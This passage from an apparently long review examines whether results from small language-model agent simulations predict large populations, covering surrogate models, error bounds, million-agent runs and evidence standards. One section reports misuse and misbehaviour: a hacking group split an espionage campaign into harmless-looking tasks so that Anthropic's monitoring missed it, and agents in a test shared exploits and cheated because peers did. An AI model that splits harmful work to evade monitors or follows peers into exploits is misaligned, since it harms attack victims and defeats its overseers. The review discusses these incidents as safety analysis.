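where B is the number of communities and v is the variance that the feeds cause in a community's response. If a feed typically shifts the response by 10 percentage points, the error is about 4 points with 4 communities and 0.8 points with 100. These figures are the same whether each community has ten members or ten thousand. A surrogate that tracks each community's average separately removes most of the error.

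When agents see only their neighbours, the population average leaves out who is connected to whom. Itkin illustrates this with Smallville, a simulated town of 25 language-model agents in which news of a Valentine's party reached 13 of them. Itkin fitted a surrogate to DeepSeek's decisions about whether to pass on such an invitation. In simulations with the surrogate, all 25 agents heard about the party when informed agents could talk to anyone. When agents had about six acquaintances each, an average of 11.4 heard, compared with about 7 for four acquaintances and 19 for ten. Itkin did not have Smallville's actual network, so the near match to 13 is weak evidence for the surrogate, but the range shows that the forecast depends strongly on the assumed network.

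As the population grew in Itkin's simulations of opinion polarisation, the error of a surrogate based on a single average levelled off if each agent kept the same number of contacts, but increased if agents gained contacts.

### Why curved responses cause lasting errors

Agents may also misread a signal independently of one another. These errors cancel if the response is a straight line, but not if it is curved. Suppose the true signal is 5, but half the agents read it as 4 and half as 6. The table gives the probability that an agent decides to work.

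| Signal the agent reads | Straight-line response | Curved response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 60% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% |
| 6 | 90% | 90% |
| **Average of the agents reading 4 and 6** | **80%** | **75%** |

A one-average surrogate uses the true signal and predicts 80%. This prediction is correct for the straight line but 5 percentage points too high for the curve, even with a million agents. The error follows from Jensen's inequality. A surrogate population avoids it if each simulated agent has its own misreading.

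Adding agents still helps up to a point, because random variation is the larger problem in small populations. Itkin puts the crossover at

N* = v/m²,

where m is the lasting error and v is now the variance of individual responses. In the example, m is 0.05 and v is 0.15² = 0.0225, so N* is 9. Beyond about nine agents, a larger population barely improves the forecast.

All these formulas assume the agent's response is known. If the fitted response is wrong, the forecast can be wrong at every population size. An error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N shows that random variation is averaging out, which would happen even if the surrogate were a poor copy of the language model.

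### How errors build up over time

A forecast that runs for many rounds uses its own earlier predictions as inputs. Let ε be the largest error the surrogate adds in one step, and let L be the most that one step can multiply an existing error. After T steps, the total error is at most

ε × (L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

or Tε when L is exactly 1. If each step adds at most 1 percentage point, the limit after 20 steps is 2 points for L = 0.5, 20 points for L = 1 and 57 points for L = 1.1.

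L can change during a run, and forecasts are most vulnerable while the group is still undecided. If agents with a majority force of 2 all update together, a lead of 1 percentage point grows to about 31 points in five rounds. An error of the same size near an even split would grow just as fast and could make the surrogate predict the wrong winner. Once nearly everyone agrees, each round shrinks a small error to about a sixth of its size.

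### How well the theory has held up

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* is a preprint by a single independent researcher, Itkin, and most of its language-model results come from DeepSeek. For the main test, Itkin fitted a simplified model to DeepSeek's work and spending decisions, then used it to simulate populations whose signals contained errors that were shared by everyone, shared within a community, or private to each agent.

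All five predictions for spending held, but two of the five for work failed. The surrogate's error stayed at 0.018 from 100 to 3,200 agents, although private errors should have cancelled as the population grew. Going from 5 to 80 communities cut the community error by a factor of only 1.93, instead of the predicted 4.

Itkin traced both failures to the strongly curved work response. The lasting error calculated from that curve is 0.018, the same as in the simulations, and it implies that the community error should fall by a factor of about 2.0. The explanation is convincing because Itkin adjusted no extra numbers to get this agreement, although it came after the results.

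Itkin then repeated the test with 13 sets of responses from models made by five companies. The core predictions held for 12 of the 13 sets: errors averaged out under a shared signal, community signals left a lasting error, and tracking communities separately repaired it. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, where tracking communities separately reduced the error by less than the required half. The crossover size N* varied from about 140 agents to about 100,000, so it has to be measured for each model. Even then it is approximate, since for the same DeepSeek responses the formula gave 29 and simulation gave 140.

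Itkin describes the main predictions as preregistered, which normally means that they were recorded before the results were known. But Itkin saved each set of predictions to a repository together with its results, and acknowledges that the repository's history cannot show which came first. A later deposit in a public archive preserves the contents but does not prove when Itkin made the predictions.

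A more serious limitation is that the test's large populations consisted of surrogates. Independent errors average out for any kind of agent, so the 12 successes out of 13 mostly confirm that the mathematics works on response curves fitted to real models. They are not evidence that a surrogate can predict how thousands of live agents would behave.

### An economic law that needs no economic behaviour

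Itkin checks whether agents that choose at random would also produce a published result before using that result to test a surrogate. EconAgent had appeared to reproduce Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.918. Itkin replaced the agents' work decisions with coin tosses and got a correlation of −0.998.

The correlation is an accounting identity because output in this simulated economy depends almost entirely on how many agents work. Output falls when fewer agents work, whatever their reasons, so reproducing the correlation does not show that a surrogate behaves like a language model.

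The simulation's Phillips curve, in which inflation tends to be lower when unemployment is higher, depends on how agents behave. Surrogates fitted to one DeepSeek model gave a correlation of −0.665, close to the −0.619 that EconAgent's GPT agents produced. Two related models gave −0.78 and −0.84 with the same prompt, so the close match may be partly luck.

Copying the agents may not be enough to predict a population's behavior if that behavior also depends on the environment. TwinMarket is a simulated stock market whose language-model investors produce occasional extreme price movements, as real markets do. Itkin's surrogates for these investors followed trends and imitated each other like the originals, but extreme movements appeared only after Itkin increased how strongly trades moved prices. How strongly trades move prices is a property of the market, so querying the agents could not have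 revealed it.

### Comparing surrogates with live groups

Predicting the behaviour of recorded groups of live agents is a harder test. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng et al., 2026) recorded more than 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents, discussing maths problems or political statements. Over eight rounds, agents exchanged short written messages with friendly and unfriendly contacts. The surrogate ignores the text of these messages and predicts each agent's next opinion from the question, the agent's assigned personality or expertise, and its contacts' current opinions.

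When El and colleagues gave the surrogate the real opinions from one round, it predicted the next round with 75–86% accuracy, depending on the model and type of question. Guessing would score 50% on their measure. When the surrogate started from the first round and continued from its own predictions, accuracy fell to 61–77%.

It did better at predicting the mix of group outcomes, such as how many groups kept their initial majority and how many overturned it. The predicted shares were off by about 3 percentage points on average for maths problems and 5 for political statements. Simulated agents changed their minds too often, but these changes largely cancelled out within a group. El and colleagues do not claim to predict what a particular group will do, and live reruns of the same group often ended differently.

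Another test used groups of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Accuracy was about 80–82% when predicting the next round and 67–70% when predicting from the start. This shows that the approach can handle newer models and groups that mix models, but the test only covered new questions, not whether a surrogate fitted to 32 agents can predict the behavior of 64.

*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) uses 9,455 of these recorded groups to test whether better predictions of individuals lead to better predictions of groups. Giving the surrogate the opinions of each agent's contacts improved individual predictions in all 16 settings and, on new questions, also improved group predictions on average. Adding opinions from earlier rounds improved individual predictions in 15 settings but did not clearly improve group predictions.

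Prediction penalty and group error can diverge widely, as they did for Llama agents discussing political statements on unfamiliar networks. The prediction penalty is lower when the surrogate assigned a higher probability to what each agent did. Group error is the average error in the forecast share of agents that agree with the statement.

| What the surrogate uses | Prediction penalty for individuals | Group error |
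|---|---|---|
| No information about other agents | 0.224 | 9 points |
| The population average | 0.183 | 21 points |
| The opinions of each agent's contacts | 0.145 | 27 points |

In Itkin's example, the surrogate that was best at predicting individuals was worst at predicting the group. Itkin chose the example for this clear reversal, so it is not typical, but someone who validated these surrogates only on individual choices would have picked the wrong one for predicting the group. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports a similar mismatch among five kinds of surrogate. It recommends shortlisting surrogates by individual accuracy, then choosing the one whose overall distribution of answers is closest to the language model's.

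Itkin's September study also included new live runs with 16, 32, 64 and 128 agents. The surrogates' errors did not fall consistently as the population grew. Itkin concludes that the runs establish neither a 1/√N decline nor a lasting error, so the July theory still lacks a convincing test on live populations of different sizes. The runs lasted only three rounds. In 9 of 23 model-question combinations, all the responses used for fitting were identical, so the data could not show which surrogate was better.

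Surrogates also transferred poorly to new questions. For Gemma agents, surrogates fitted to four old statements had a group error of about 27 percentage points on 20 new statements. Fitting them to each new statement reduced the error to 11 points.

A simple rule may predict better than an elaborate surrogate. In a final test with 24 more statements, Itkin used a rule with two numbers, the probability that an agent will agree next round if it currently agrees and the probability if it currently disagrees. When fitted to the first three rounds of a Qwen group, this rule had less than a tenth of the squared error of a surrogate that also used the network. Itkin recommends including such simple rules in every comparison and choosing the acceptable error before fitting anything.

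### The right total from the wrong individuals

Even an accurate group forecast may come from agents that don't behave like the individuals they represent. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model agents with people who had played a prisoner's dilemma on a large network. In this study the language model is the surrogate for a person, but the problem of validation is the same.

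On a grid of 625 players, Llama 4 agents reproduced the overall pattern of human cooperation, which fell in the early rounds and then levelled off. But individual cooperation rates varied less among the agents, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points compared with 17 among people. The agents also reacted differently to their neighbours. After an agent had cooperated, its probability of cooperating again typically differed from the human probability by about 40 percentage points. Making a fifth of the agents choose at random reduced this gap to about 26 points.

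Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose Llama 4 from nine models because its overall cooperation rate was closest to the human one, so part of the agreement between the two rates comes from that selection. The other models cooperated at markedly different levels under the same rules.

A surrogate's errors about individual behaviour matter most when conditions change. Suppose that real agents cooperate with probability 0.2 + 0.5c, where c is the share of the population that cooperated in the previous round. Cooperation settles at 40%. A surrogate that always cooperates with probability 0.4 gives the same overall rate. If agents that always cooperate replace a fifth of the population, the surrogate predicts that cooperation will rise to 52%. In the real population it rises to 60%, because the remaining agents cooperate more when others do.

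### Messages, tools, learning and new models

A table of choices requires a complete list of situations, which doesn't exist for agents that exchange open-ended messages. El and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only the opinion behind each message, which works if the wording has little further effect. Itkin showed Gemma and Qwen agents the same opinions, either as the original messages or as bare statements of position. Replacing the messages with bare statements affected the two models' answers differently, so discarding the text can lose information that influences how agents respond.

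Tools create a similar difficulty because an agent that edits shared software or buys goods changes the situations other agents will face. The simulation therefore also needs an accurate model of the software or the market. Learning is another problem because the stored probabilities are fixed, so the table becomes outdated if agents keep notes on what worked or their developer retrains them.

A surrogate can sometimes ignore most of an agent's history. Itkin measured how earlier interactions affected DeepSeek's attitude towards a topic. Together, the earlier interactions had 47% as much weight as the current one, but only the most recent few had any influence, so a surrogate could ignore the rest. That would not work for an agent that still acts on a broken promise from a hundred rounds ago.

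A fitted formula can also fail in situations that were missing from its training data. Some of the surrogates in Itkin's September study used both an agent's initial opinion and its opinion two rounds earlier. These were always the same in the three-round training data, so it was impossible to tell from the data which one mattered. They can differ from the fourth round onward, so surrogates that fit the training data equally well can make different forecasts. Larger populations also encounter rare situations more often. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of facing a particular situation in each round, it will occur about once every 1,000 rounds in a group of 10 and about once per round in a population of 10,000.

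Surrogates extend an experiment to larger populations, but not to more capable models. According to *APS* (2026), a learned surrogate generally needs new model answers and further training whenever the model, prompt format, population or topic changes. Even a small prompt change can matter. For example, adding a one-sentence tally removed the decline in GPT-4o's majority force. Refitting takes few resources once a new model is available, but nobody can query a model that does not exist yet. Forecasting its behaviour would mean extrapolating fitted numbers such as β from a handful of older models.

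## What large simulations and deployed agents show

A few research groups have run simulations with tens of thousands of language-model agents, or even a million, instead of predicting a large population's behavior from a surrogate. Most of these groups wanted to imitate human society, not to measure the effect of population size. A run with a million agents tests an extrapolation only if someone also runs the same set-up with fewer agents.

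### How much a million agents do

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated social networks modelled on X and Reddit. A recommendation system picks posts for each agent to read, and the agent chooses actions such as posting, liking and following. The agents ran on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. In the largest run, a million regular agents and 196 core agents with many followers used the network for 60 time steps, each representing three minutes. The experiment took up to a week on 24 graphics processors.

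Each regular agent had a 1% chance of getting a turn in each step, or an average of 0.6 turns over the whole run. About 55% of regular agents never got a turn, 33% got one, and 12% got two or more. An agent needs a second turn to answer a reply to its own post, so nearly nine in ten regular agents could not have had a back-and-forth exchange. By comparison, each agent in De Marzo and colleagues' consensus experiment updated its opinion about ten times.

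*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes large social simulations as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each agent's behaviour, so a designer can add agents by compromising on one of the others. AgentTorch, another simulator that Yang and colleagues list, reaches 8.4 million agents by querying a language model about types of people, such as an age or gender group, rather than about each agent. Its results are therefore subject to the surrogate errors described in the previous section.

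In the million-agent run, a core agent posted four true news stories and a false version of each. For every story, more of the later posts resembled the false version. However, all four false versions, but none of the true ones, ended in hashtags such as "#EducationCrisis". The false claims were also more startling, so their wording could explain some of the difference. Yang and colleagues did not repeat this experiment with a smaller population, so the results don't establish whether a million agents spread false news differently from a thousand.

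The agents in AgentSociety, a simulator of everyday social life, were much more active. More than 10,000 of them had about 5 million interactions with each other and their surroundings, an average of up to 500 each. The experiments covered political polarisation, inflammatory messages, a universal basic income and hurricanes, but not the effects of population size. In a separate engineering test, the software simulated 30,000 agents faster than real time on 24 graphics processors, but the test did not measure whether 30,000 agents behave differently from 300.

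### Two comparisons across sizes

Yang and colleagues compared population sizes in two smaller experiments. In the first, the 196 core agents advised a successful writer on whether to risk her time on an ambitious novel, initially on a network of their own, then with 10,000 regular agents added, and then with 100,000. Their advice became more varied as the network grew, and GPT-4o-mini rated it more helpful.

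The added agents had their own invented personalities, professions and interests, so the core agents also had a wider range of posts to read. Ten thousand agents with the same profile might have added much less. Population size and diversity grew together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The second comparison tested whether agents follow an early vote on a post containing a false statement, such as "Shanghai is a twin city of Atlanta". Each post started with one like, one dislike or neither, and another model scored how strongly the agents' comments disagreed with it. The starting vote made no visible difference with 100 agents, but with 10,000, comments disagreed significantly more when the post had started with a dislike. Yang and colleagues concluded that herding becomes more pronounced in larger populations.

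The details of the set-up suggest another explanation, because the number of posts grew in step with the number of agents:

| Agents | New posts per step | Posts available to read | New comments per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 50 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 500 | 129 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 1,393 |

For an individual agent, the largest network was much like the smallest. In each step, about a tenth of the agents got a turn, and each of them read five posts. That meant 50 readings of 50 available posts with 100 agents, and 5,000 readings of 5,000 posts with 10,000 agents. Each post therefore had about one reader per step at every size, and agents wrote just under one new comment for every two new posts.

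The largest run, with 10,000 agents, was roughly equivalent to 100 copies of the smallest, 100-agent run side by side. It produced 100 times as many comments, which would make the margin of error about ten times narrower. An effect too small to see in the smallest run could then become obvious in the largest, even if the agents behaved the same way. Running the 100-agent network 100 times and pooling the comments would show whether this happened.

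### When early luck persists

The song experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* used 168,480 agents in total, but no more than 1,440 in any one population, and each agent took only one turn. Its advantage over the million-agent run is repetition, since each model was tested in 16 separate populations of 720 agents that could see recommendation counts.

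Those repeated runs complicate the finding that chance matters less in larger populations. When agents could not see one another's choices, two populations of 720 agents gave each song nearly the same share of recommendations. When agents could see counts of those choices, the shares differed significantly more between populations for all 13 models. The first 30 agents' choices were a better predictor of the remaining 690 agents' recommendations than the songs' independent appeal was. This held for every model when the list was sorted by popularity, and for 12 models when the counts were shown but the songs were in random order.

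A standard example from probability theory shows how early chance can have a lasting effect in a population of any size. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls settles at a value that differs each time the process is run, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Drawing another million balls makes the share more stable, but the value it settles at is no easier to predict before the first draw.

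The song agents also read the lyrics, so the urn exaggerates the role of luck. But in both processes, unlike in the naming game, early choices count forever. Agents in Flint and colleagues' naming game keep choosing and remember only their last five encounters, so the bias toward the favoured word has time to undo an early accident. It is therefore safer to predict that chance will average out when agents revise their choices than when each adds one permanent vote. All the populations with visible counts had 720 agents, so the song experiment does not show how much predictability would change at 72,000.

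### Who drives a population of a million

Researchers can also use a large population to study which members produce a collective outcome, and whether a small sample would give the same answer. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) does this with two weeks of public data from 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky. Its method assigns each user a share of the credit for a population-wide figure, but does not establish what would have happened without that user.

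One of those figures is the "heat" of a topic, which combines average reach (based on follower counts), average number of posts and average number of replies received. The formula for a user's share of the credit is simple:

share = ⅓ × (share of reach + share of posts + share of replies).

A user with 2% of the group's reach, 1% of its posts on the topic and none of the replies gets 1% of the credit. The table adds up users' shares of the credit for one technology topic. The "visible" users come from the 5% with the most followers and topic activity.

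| Users included | Top 1% by followers | Next 9% | Remaining 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.67 million | 3.7% | 19.9% | 76.4% |
| 100 visible users | 11.3% | 36.7% | 52.0% |
| 10,000 visible users | 10.7% | 40.1% | 49.2% |
| 100 random users | 0.8% | 9.7% | 89.5% |
| 100,000 random users | 3.9% | 19.5% | 76.6% |

The study emphasises the first two rows, in which the combined credit of the top two groups doubles from 24% to 48%. It acknowledges that most of this difference comes from how the sample was chosen. Increasing the sample from 100 visible users to 10,000 hardly changes the result, because the larger sample leaves out the same people.

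Size matters for the random samples because only about 5,000 to 10,000 users engaged with any given topic, so a random sample of 100 contains fewer than one of them on average. A small sample can represent the population fairly and still miss the few users who produce the outcome.

Multiplying everyone's share by the same number cannot generally correct for a small sample. The study proves that this correction always works if the population-wide figure is a plain average over users, but can fail for other figures. It can fail for heat, for example, because the heat formula uses separate totals for reach, posts and replies, which change by different factors between the sample and the full population. Even for a plain average, the correction only adjusts the users in the sample and does nothing about the missing ones.

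This is a useful warning for anyone who fills a simulation with prominent personalities. The first size comparison in *OASIS*, for example, collected advice only from the 196 core agents, all modelled on real users with large followings. But the Bluesky accounts belong mostly to people, and the researchers filtered out likely bots, so the result is not evidence about a million language-model agents. They also analysed a neural network at full scale, but it was fitted to reproduce the heat formula and involved no language model.

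The tests with language models were much smaller. One used 10 agents and another used 20. A third used 1,000, but a language model wrote only a small set of personalities, opinions and messages, and fixed rules determined how the messages spread. According to the study, whether language models would produce an outcome with a million agents is untested.

### A benchmark based on human behaviour

Large simulations often assume that agents can stand in for people. Bin Tareaf (2026) tested that assumption in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, using 9,115 runs of twelve small open models. The models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a bargaining game, a number-choosing game and a naming game. The standard groups were small, with 2 agents in the dilemma, 4 in the public goods game and 24 in the naming game.

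The benchmark rates findings, not models, on three levels:

| Rating | What a finding must do |
|---|---|
| Exploratory | Appear in at least one model under the standard set-up |
| Robust | Also keep its direction in at least 80% of altered set-ups, in at least three model families, and not reverse when the payoffs no longer reward the familiar result |
| Transferable | Also match the human figure within a set margin, through a mechanism consistent with the one seen in people |

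Only the formation of shared names reached the second level, and nothing reached the third. Ten of the twelve models formed a convention under the standard set-up. Three model families met the robustness requirement, and three was the minimum needed. Bin Tareaf set the margins for matching human data before the first run, but did not include the rating scale in that plan.

In the public goods game, eight of eleven models contributed close to the human average in the first round. People tend to contribute less as the game continues, but seven of the models increased their contributions and only one reduced them. By the last round, no model matched the human figure.

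These ratings do not measure whether small groups of agents predict large ones. Agents could behave very differently from people and still be predictable from a small test, or they could match people in groups of four but not in groups of 400. The altered set-ups included groups of 8 and 50 agents, but the robustness score combines them with changes to personality, memory and wording, so a finding could fail at one group size and still count as robust.

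One of the benchmark's checks is relevant to extrapolation. In the naming game, all agents saw the same ten names in the same order, and six models reached agreement as early as the test could detect it. Full records survive for five of those models, and they show that the agents in each of the first 20 meetings both chose the first name on the list. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, the five models still agreed on a name, but took 75 to 129 meetings instead of 50.

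Agents that all pick the first item on a list will agree in a population of any size, as long as they all see the list in the same order. Under that condition, their success among 24 agents would correctly predict success among 24,000. Someone who mistook this for negotiation would be unprepared if agreement failed in a larger system where developers list the options in different orders.

In the same benchmark, swapping the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. If two research teams test different population sizes with slightly different prompts, the prompts alone could produce a gap that large, which could be mistaken for an effect of population size.

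### Agents in use

Researchers have also published studies of deployed agents on Chirper.ai and Moltbook, two social networks for AI agents. Records from such networks cover agents that people chose to set up, often over longer periods than an experimenter could pay for, and can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. They are much less suited to measuring the effect of population size, because other things change as a network grows.

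The mix of models can change as a network grows. Suppose that 90% of agents running on model A follow a shared convention, compared with 50% of those running on model B. If model A's share of the network falls from 80% to 20% as the network grows, the overall rate drops from 82% to 58%. An observer who knew only the number of agents would see compliance decline with size, although neither kind of agent had changed. Correcting for this requires knowing which model runs each account, which public profiles may not show.

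Human direction causes a similar problem. If a thousand agents begin promoting the same idea, they may have influenced one another, or one person may have given them all the same instruction. The posts could look identical in both cases, but only mutual influence would be evidence about how agents behave in large groups.

Anthropic's enzyme search in September 2026 used about 950 Claude agents, more than most experiments use. A discovery by such a group shows that many agents can contribute to one search. Measuring what their number added would require repeating the search with perhaps 95 agents and the same total compute, and recording which decisions people made.

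Changing membership makes even the population size hard to define. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) studied a technology forum on Voat, a Reddit-like site. About 576 people used the forum in a typical 30-day period, but only about 32 were active on a given day, so N varies by a factor of 18 depending on which figure is used. The monthly figure suits questions about how many people an idea could reach, while the daily figure is closer to the number who could take part in a conversation.

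Tomašević and colleagues also built a simulated version of the forum, starting with 50 agents and adding and removing some every day. They ran it 30 times and note that nearly all such studies report a single run. The simulation matched the real forum in the number of users and new discussions, but it produced more comments and longer threads. The same pairs of agents also met again less often than real users did, probably in part because the agents had no memory of their own. Repeated contact matters for extrapolation because fixed partners changed both whether agents agreed and which word won in some versions of the naming game.

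### When safe agents form an unsafe group

Incidents involving deployed agents are evidence of what can go wrong in a group even when each member passes its tests. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that safety properties often don't carry over from individual agents to groups. A group may lack a safety property that all its members have, or have a dangerous ability that none of them has alone.

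The clearest example of a harmful plan divided among agents is a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude split the work into harmless-looking tasks and passed them to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed because the tasks were harmful only in combination. This is strong evidence that checking agents one at a time can miss a dangerous plan. We can learn little from it about the difference between ten agents and a thousand, since a plan can be divided among just a few.

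Anderson also describes how OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The agents shared working exploits on a hidden message board, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. The group may have encouraged bad behaviour more than it created it, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring and used models with weakened refusals for the test. Anderson calls some of the conclusions somewhat speculative.

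In a separate Anthropic experiment that the review cites, coordinated agents found about as many security flaws as agents working alone when both used the same amount of text. Anderson expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where agents can combine weaknesses found in different parts of a system and act in parallel before defenders respond.

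## What evidence would justify a claim about a larger population

Applying the results of a small experiment to a large population requires an argument, and researchers mostly rely on one of four. Each depends on a premise that the small experiment cannot establish.

### A fitted trend continues

1. At the tested sizes, the outcome follows a certain curve.
2. The outcome keeps following that curve up to the target size.
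3. Therefore, the curve gives the outcome at the target size.

The successful forecast from teams of 5 to teams of 30 extended a curve beyond the tested sizes. When such a forecast fails, it is usually because the curve changes shape beyond those sizes.

Even when a fitted curve has the right shape, its forecasts become less precise the further they extend beyond the data. Suppose a researcher measures agreement among 10 agents and among 100, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and draws a straight line through the two results against the logarithm of the number of agents. The forecast has a standard error of 11 points at 1,000 agents, 18 at 10,000 and 25 at 100,000.

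Researchers who train language models have tested this kind of extrapolation much more thoroughly than researchers who study groups of agents. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The curves predicted how well models with up to 268 million parameters would predict text. When extended to still larger models, curves fitted to separate samples of the same small models gave very different forecasts. The forecast of which of two model designs would perform better also depended on whether the team assumed that both would eventually level off at the same error.

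Text prediction improves unusually smoothly as models scale up. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that scores improved predictably on only 18 of 46 tasks (39%). On one test of common sense, scores followed a clean trend in one team's experiments but rose and fell in another's, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Collective outcomes seem more like these task scores than like text prediction, since they also depend on set-up details and can have thresholds.

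### Why a sweep below a threshold cannot reveal it

A *size sweep* is an experiment repeated at several population sizes with everything else specified in advance. Suppose that every agent needs a connection to a shared database, which accepts at most 1,000. A sweep from 10 to 900 agents would show no problem, and its results would be the same if the limit were 2,000 or if there were no limit. Reading the database's documentation would distinguish these three possibilities, but repeating the sweep would not.

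*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reaches the same conclusion about training. A model learning to add four-digit numbers began to improve much more steeply at around 415 training examples. A fitted curve could predict the later results only if the data used to fit it included runs with at least 720 examples. If a sharp enough change lies far enough beyond the largest run, no current method can extrapolate past it.

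Sometimes a different measurement reveals what the sweep misses. In the consensus experiment, the majority force β determines how often an agent breaks with a unanimous group. Consider one model with β = 3 and another with β = 5, and assume that neither value changes with population size:

| | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical dissenters among 90 agents | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Result of a sweep up to 90 agents | full agreement | full agreement |
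| Typical dissenters among 5,000 agents | 12 | 0.2 |
| Result with 5,000 agents | some always disagree | full agreement |

The sweep shows no difference between the models, but if a researcher shows single agents a unanimous list 4,000 times, the first model should dissent about 10 times and the second probably not at all. Recording how often agents dissent therefore gives researchers a warning they would miss if they recorded only whether the group agrees. They would get no such warning of the database limit, because nothing about the agents changes as they approach it.

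### A limit theorem applies

1. As N grows, the outcome in any population that meets certain conditions approaches a known value.
2. The planned system meets those conditions.
3. The planned system is large enough for the approximation to be good.
4. Therefore, its outcome will be close to that value.

Mean-field forecasts have this form, and when they fail, the cause is usually an unmet condition rather than the mathematics. They typically require that agents respond in the same way at every population size, make independent random errors and mix as the equation assumes. Longer opinion lists changed how agents responded in some models, and fixed partners violated the mixing assumption.

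A researcher can test the conditions separately. If agents' errors are independent, the spread between runs should halve when the population quadruples. If it instead falls from 4 percentage points with 100 agents to 3 points with 400, some of the variation must come from a cause that many agents share, such as the same misleading document. If the shared part stays constant, adding agents will never reduce the spread below about 2.6 points.

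Researchers also have to measure how many agents it takes for chance to stop mattering, because in the naming game that number ranged from 2 to about 10,000.

### The mechanism does not depend on size

1. In small populations, a particular mechanism produces the outcome.
2. The mechanism works in the same way in the larger population.
3. Nothing that appears only in the larger population outweighs it.
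4. Therefore, the larger population will have the same kind of outcome.

*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research programme called *generative safety*, based on this argument. Researchers choose a risk, write down rules of interaction that might produce it, and run agents under those rules to see whether it appears. They then vary the rules to find thresholds, test interventions in the same environment, and compare the results with data from deployed systems.

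In one experiment, agents browsed a feed of 48 news items and chose which to endorse. The researchers changed the order on every visit and varied the number of likes separately. Agents chose almost entirely from the first few positions. Having some likes helped an item near the top, but more likes added nothing, and items near the bottom were almost never chosen even with many likes. A small controlled experiment like this can separate the effects of position and likes. Observing a feed sorted by popularity would not, because the most liked items are also at the top.

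An agent's preference for the top of the page should not depend on how many other agents exist. But a larger population writes more posts, and the platform's ranking rule decides which of them reach the top. The population's attention could therefore shift to different content even if each agent behaved exactly as before. Arguments that extrapolate from a mechanism usually fail in this way, because a new influence changes the result even though the mechanism still operates.

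The strongest objection to generative safety is that producing a phenomenon in a simulation shows only one way it can arise. Herding in a deployed system might have another cause. Pierucci and colleagues address this with a final comparison against field data, and an intervention is an even better test. If shuffling the feed stops herding in the simulation but not on the real platform, the proposed mechanism is at best incomplete. The search for thresholds is also limited to the conditions that researchers try. In the news experiment, the threshold was in the number of likes, not the number of agents.

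### A bound holds at every size

1. If the system enforces a certain rule, the outcome cannot be worse than a certain limit, whatever the agents choose.
2. The system enforces that rule at the target size.
3. Therefore, the outcome will be no worse than the limit.

If a payment service refuses any purchase that would take the agents' combined spending above $1,000, they can lose at most $1,000, whether there are ten of them or a million. This bound doesn't depend on predicting what the agents will do, so it also covers models that don't exist yet.

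The argument fails if agents can get around the rule, for example by opening an account with another service. More capable agents are more likely to find a way around it, so tests of enforcement with weak models provide little evidence about strong ones. A bound can also be true but useless, as when a limit of $10 per agent allows a total loss of $1 million across 100,000 agents.

A related mistake is to apply a theorem about a procedure to a system that doesn't enforce that procedure. For example, the classic theorem about reaching agreement despite malicious agents applies to a system only if the system makes its agents follow a suitable procedure.

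### From "possible" to "expected in deployment"

The evidence a claim needs depends on how much it asserts:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The outcome is possible | One well-documented run |
| It is common at the tested size | Repeated independent runs, with more than one wording of the prompt |
| It will persist in a larger population | A correct forecast, made in advance, for a larger size left out of the fitting, plus a tested explanation of why size matters |
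| It will persist with a stronger model | A correct forecast, made in advance, for a newer model |
| It is expected in deployment | All of the above, plus a pilot whose agents, tools and users match the planned system |

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose a similar scale in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, in which exploratory claims need modest checks and policy recommendations need the strongest. Their experiment shows why these checks should include wording. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, they told GPT-5.2 agents to maximise their payoff, either in plain prose or in a bulleted list with the same meaning. Cooperation was 76 percentage points lower with the list. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a researcher who checked only DeepSeek would have concluded that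 layout doesn't matter.

Checking every design choice in every model would be too expensive for most research groups. Ye and colleagues reply that researchers can concentrate on the choices most likely to affect their claim and list the ones they did not test. A wording that lowers cooperation by 20 points at every population size does not undermine a claim about the effect of size. The wording matters if it changes that effect, and researchers can find that out only by testing it at two or more sizes.

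Realistic conversations are poor evidence for claims in any row below the first. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) criticises researchers for treating plausible transcripts as evidence that a simulated society is realistic. Matching a group total is better evidence, but it only supports claims about that total. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that their agents matched human cooperation overall but not individually, and they recommend checking individual behaviour and decision rules separately.

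### A study that could test an extrapolation

Suppose a company plans a system in which thousands of agents must settle on one of two file formats. Researchers could test populations of 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 agents and measure the share that use the more common format.

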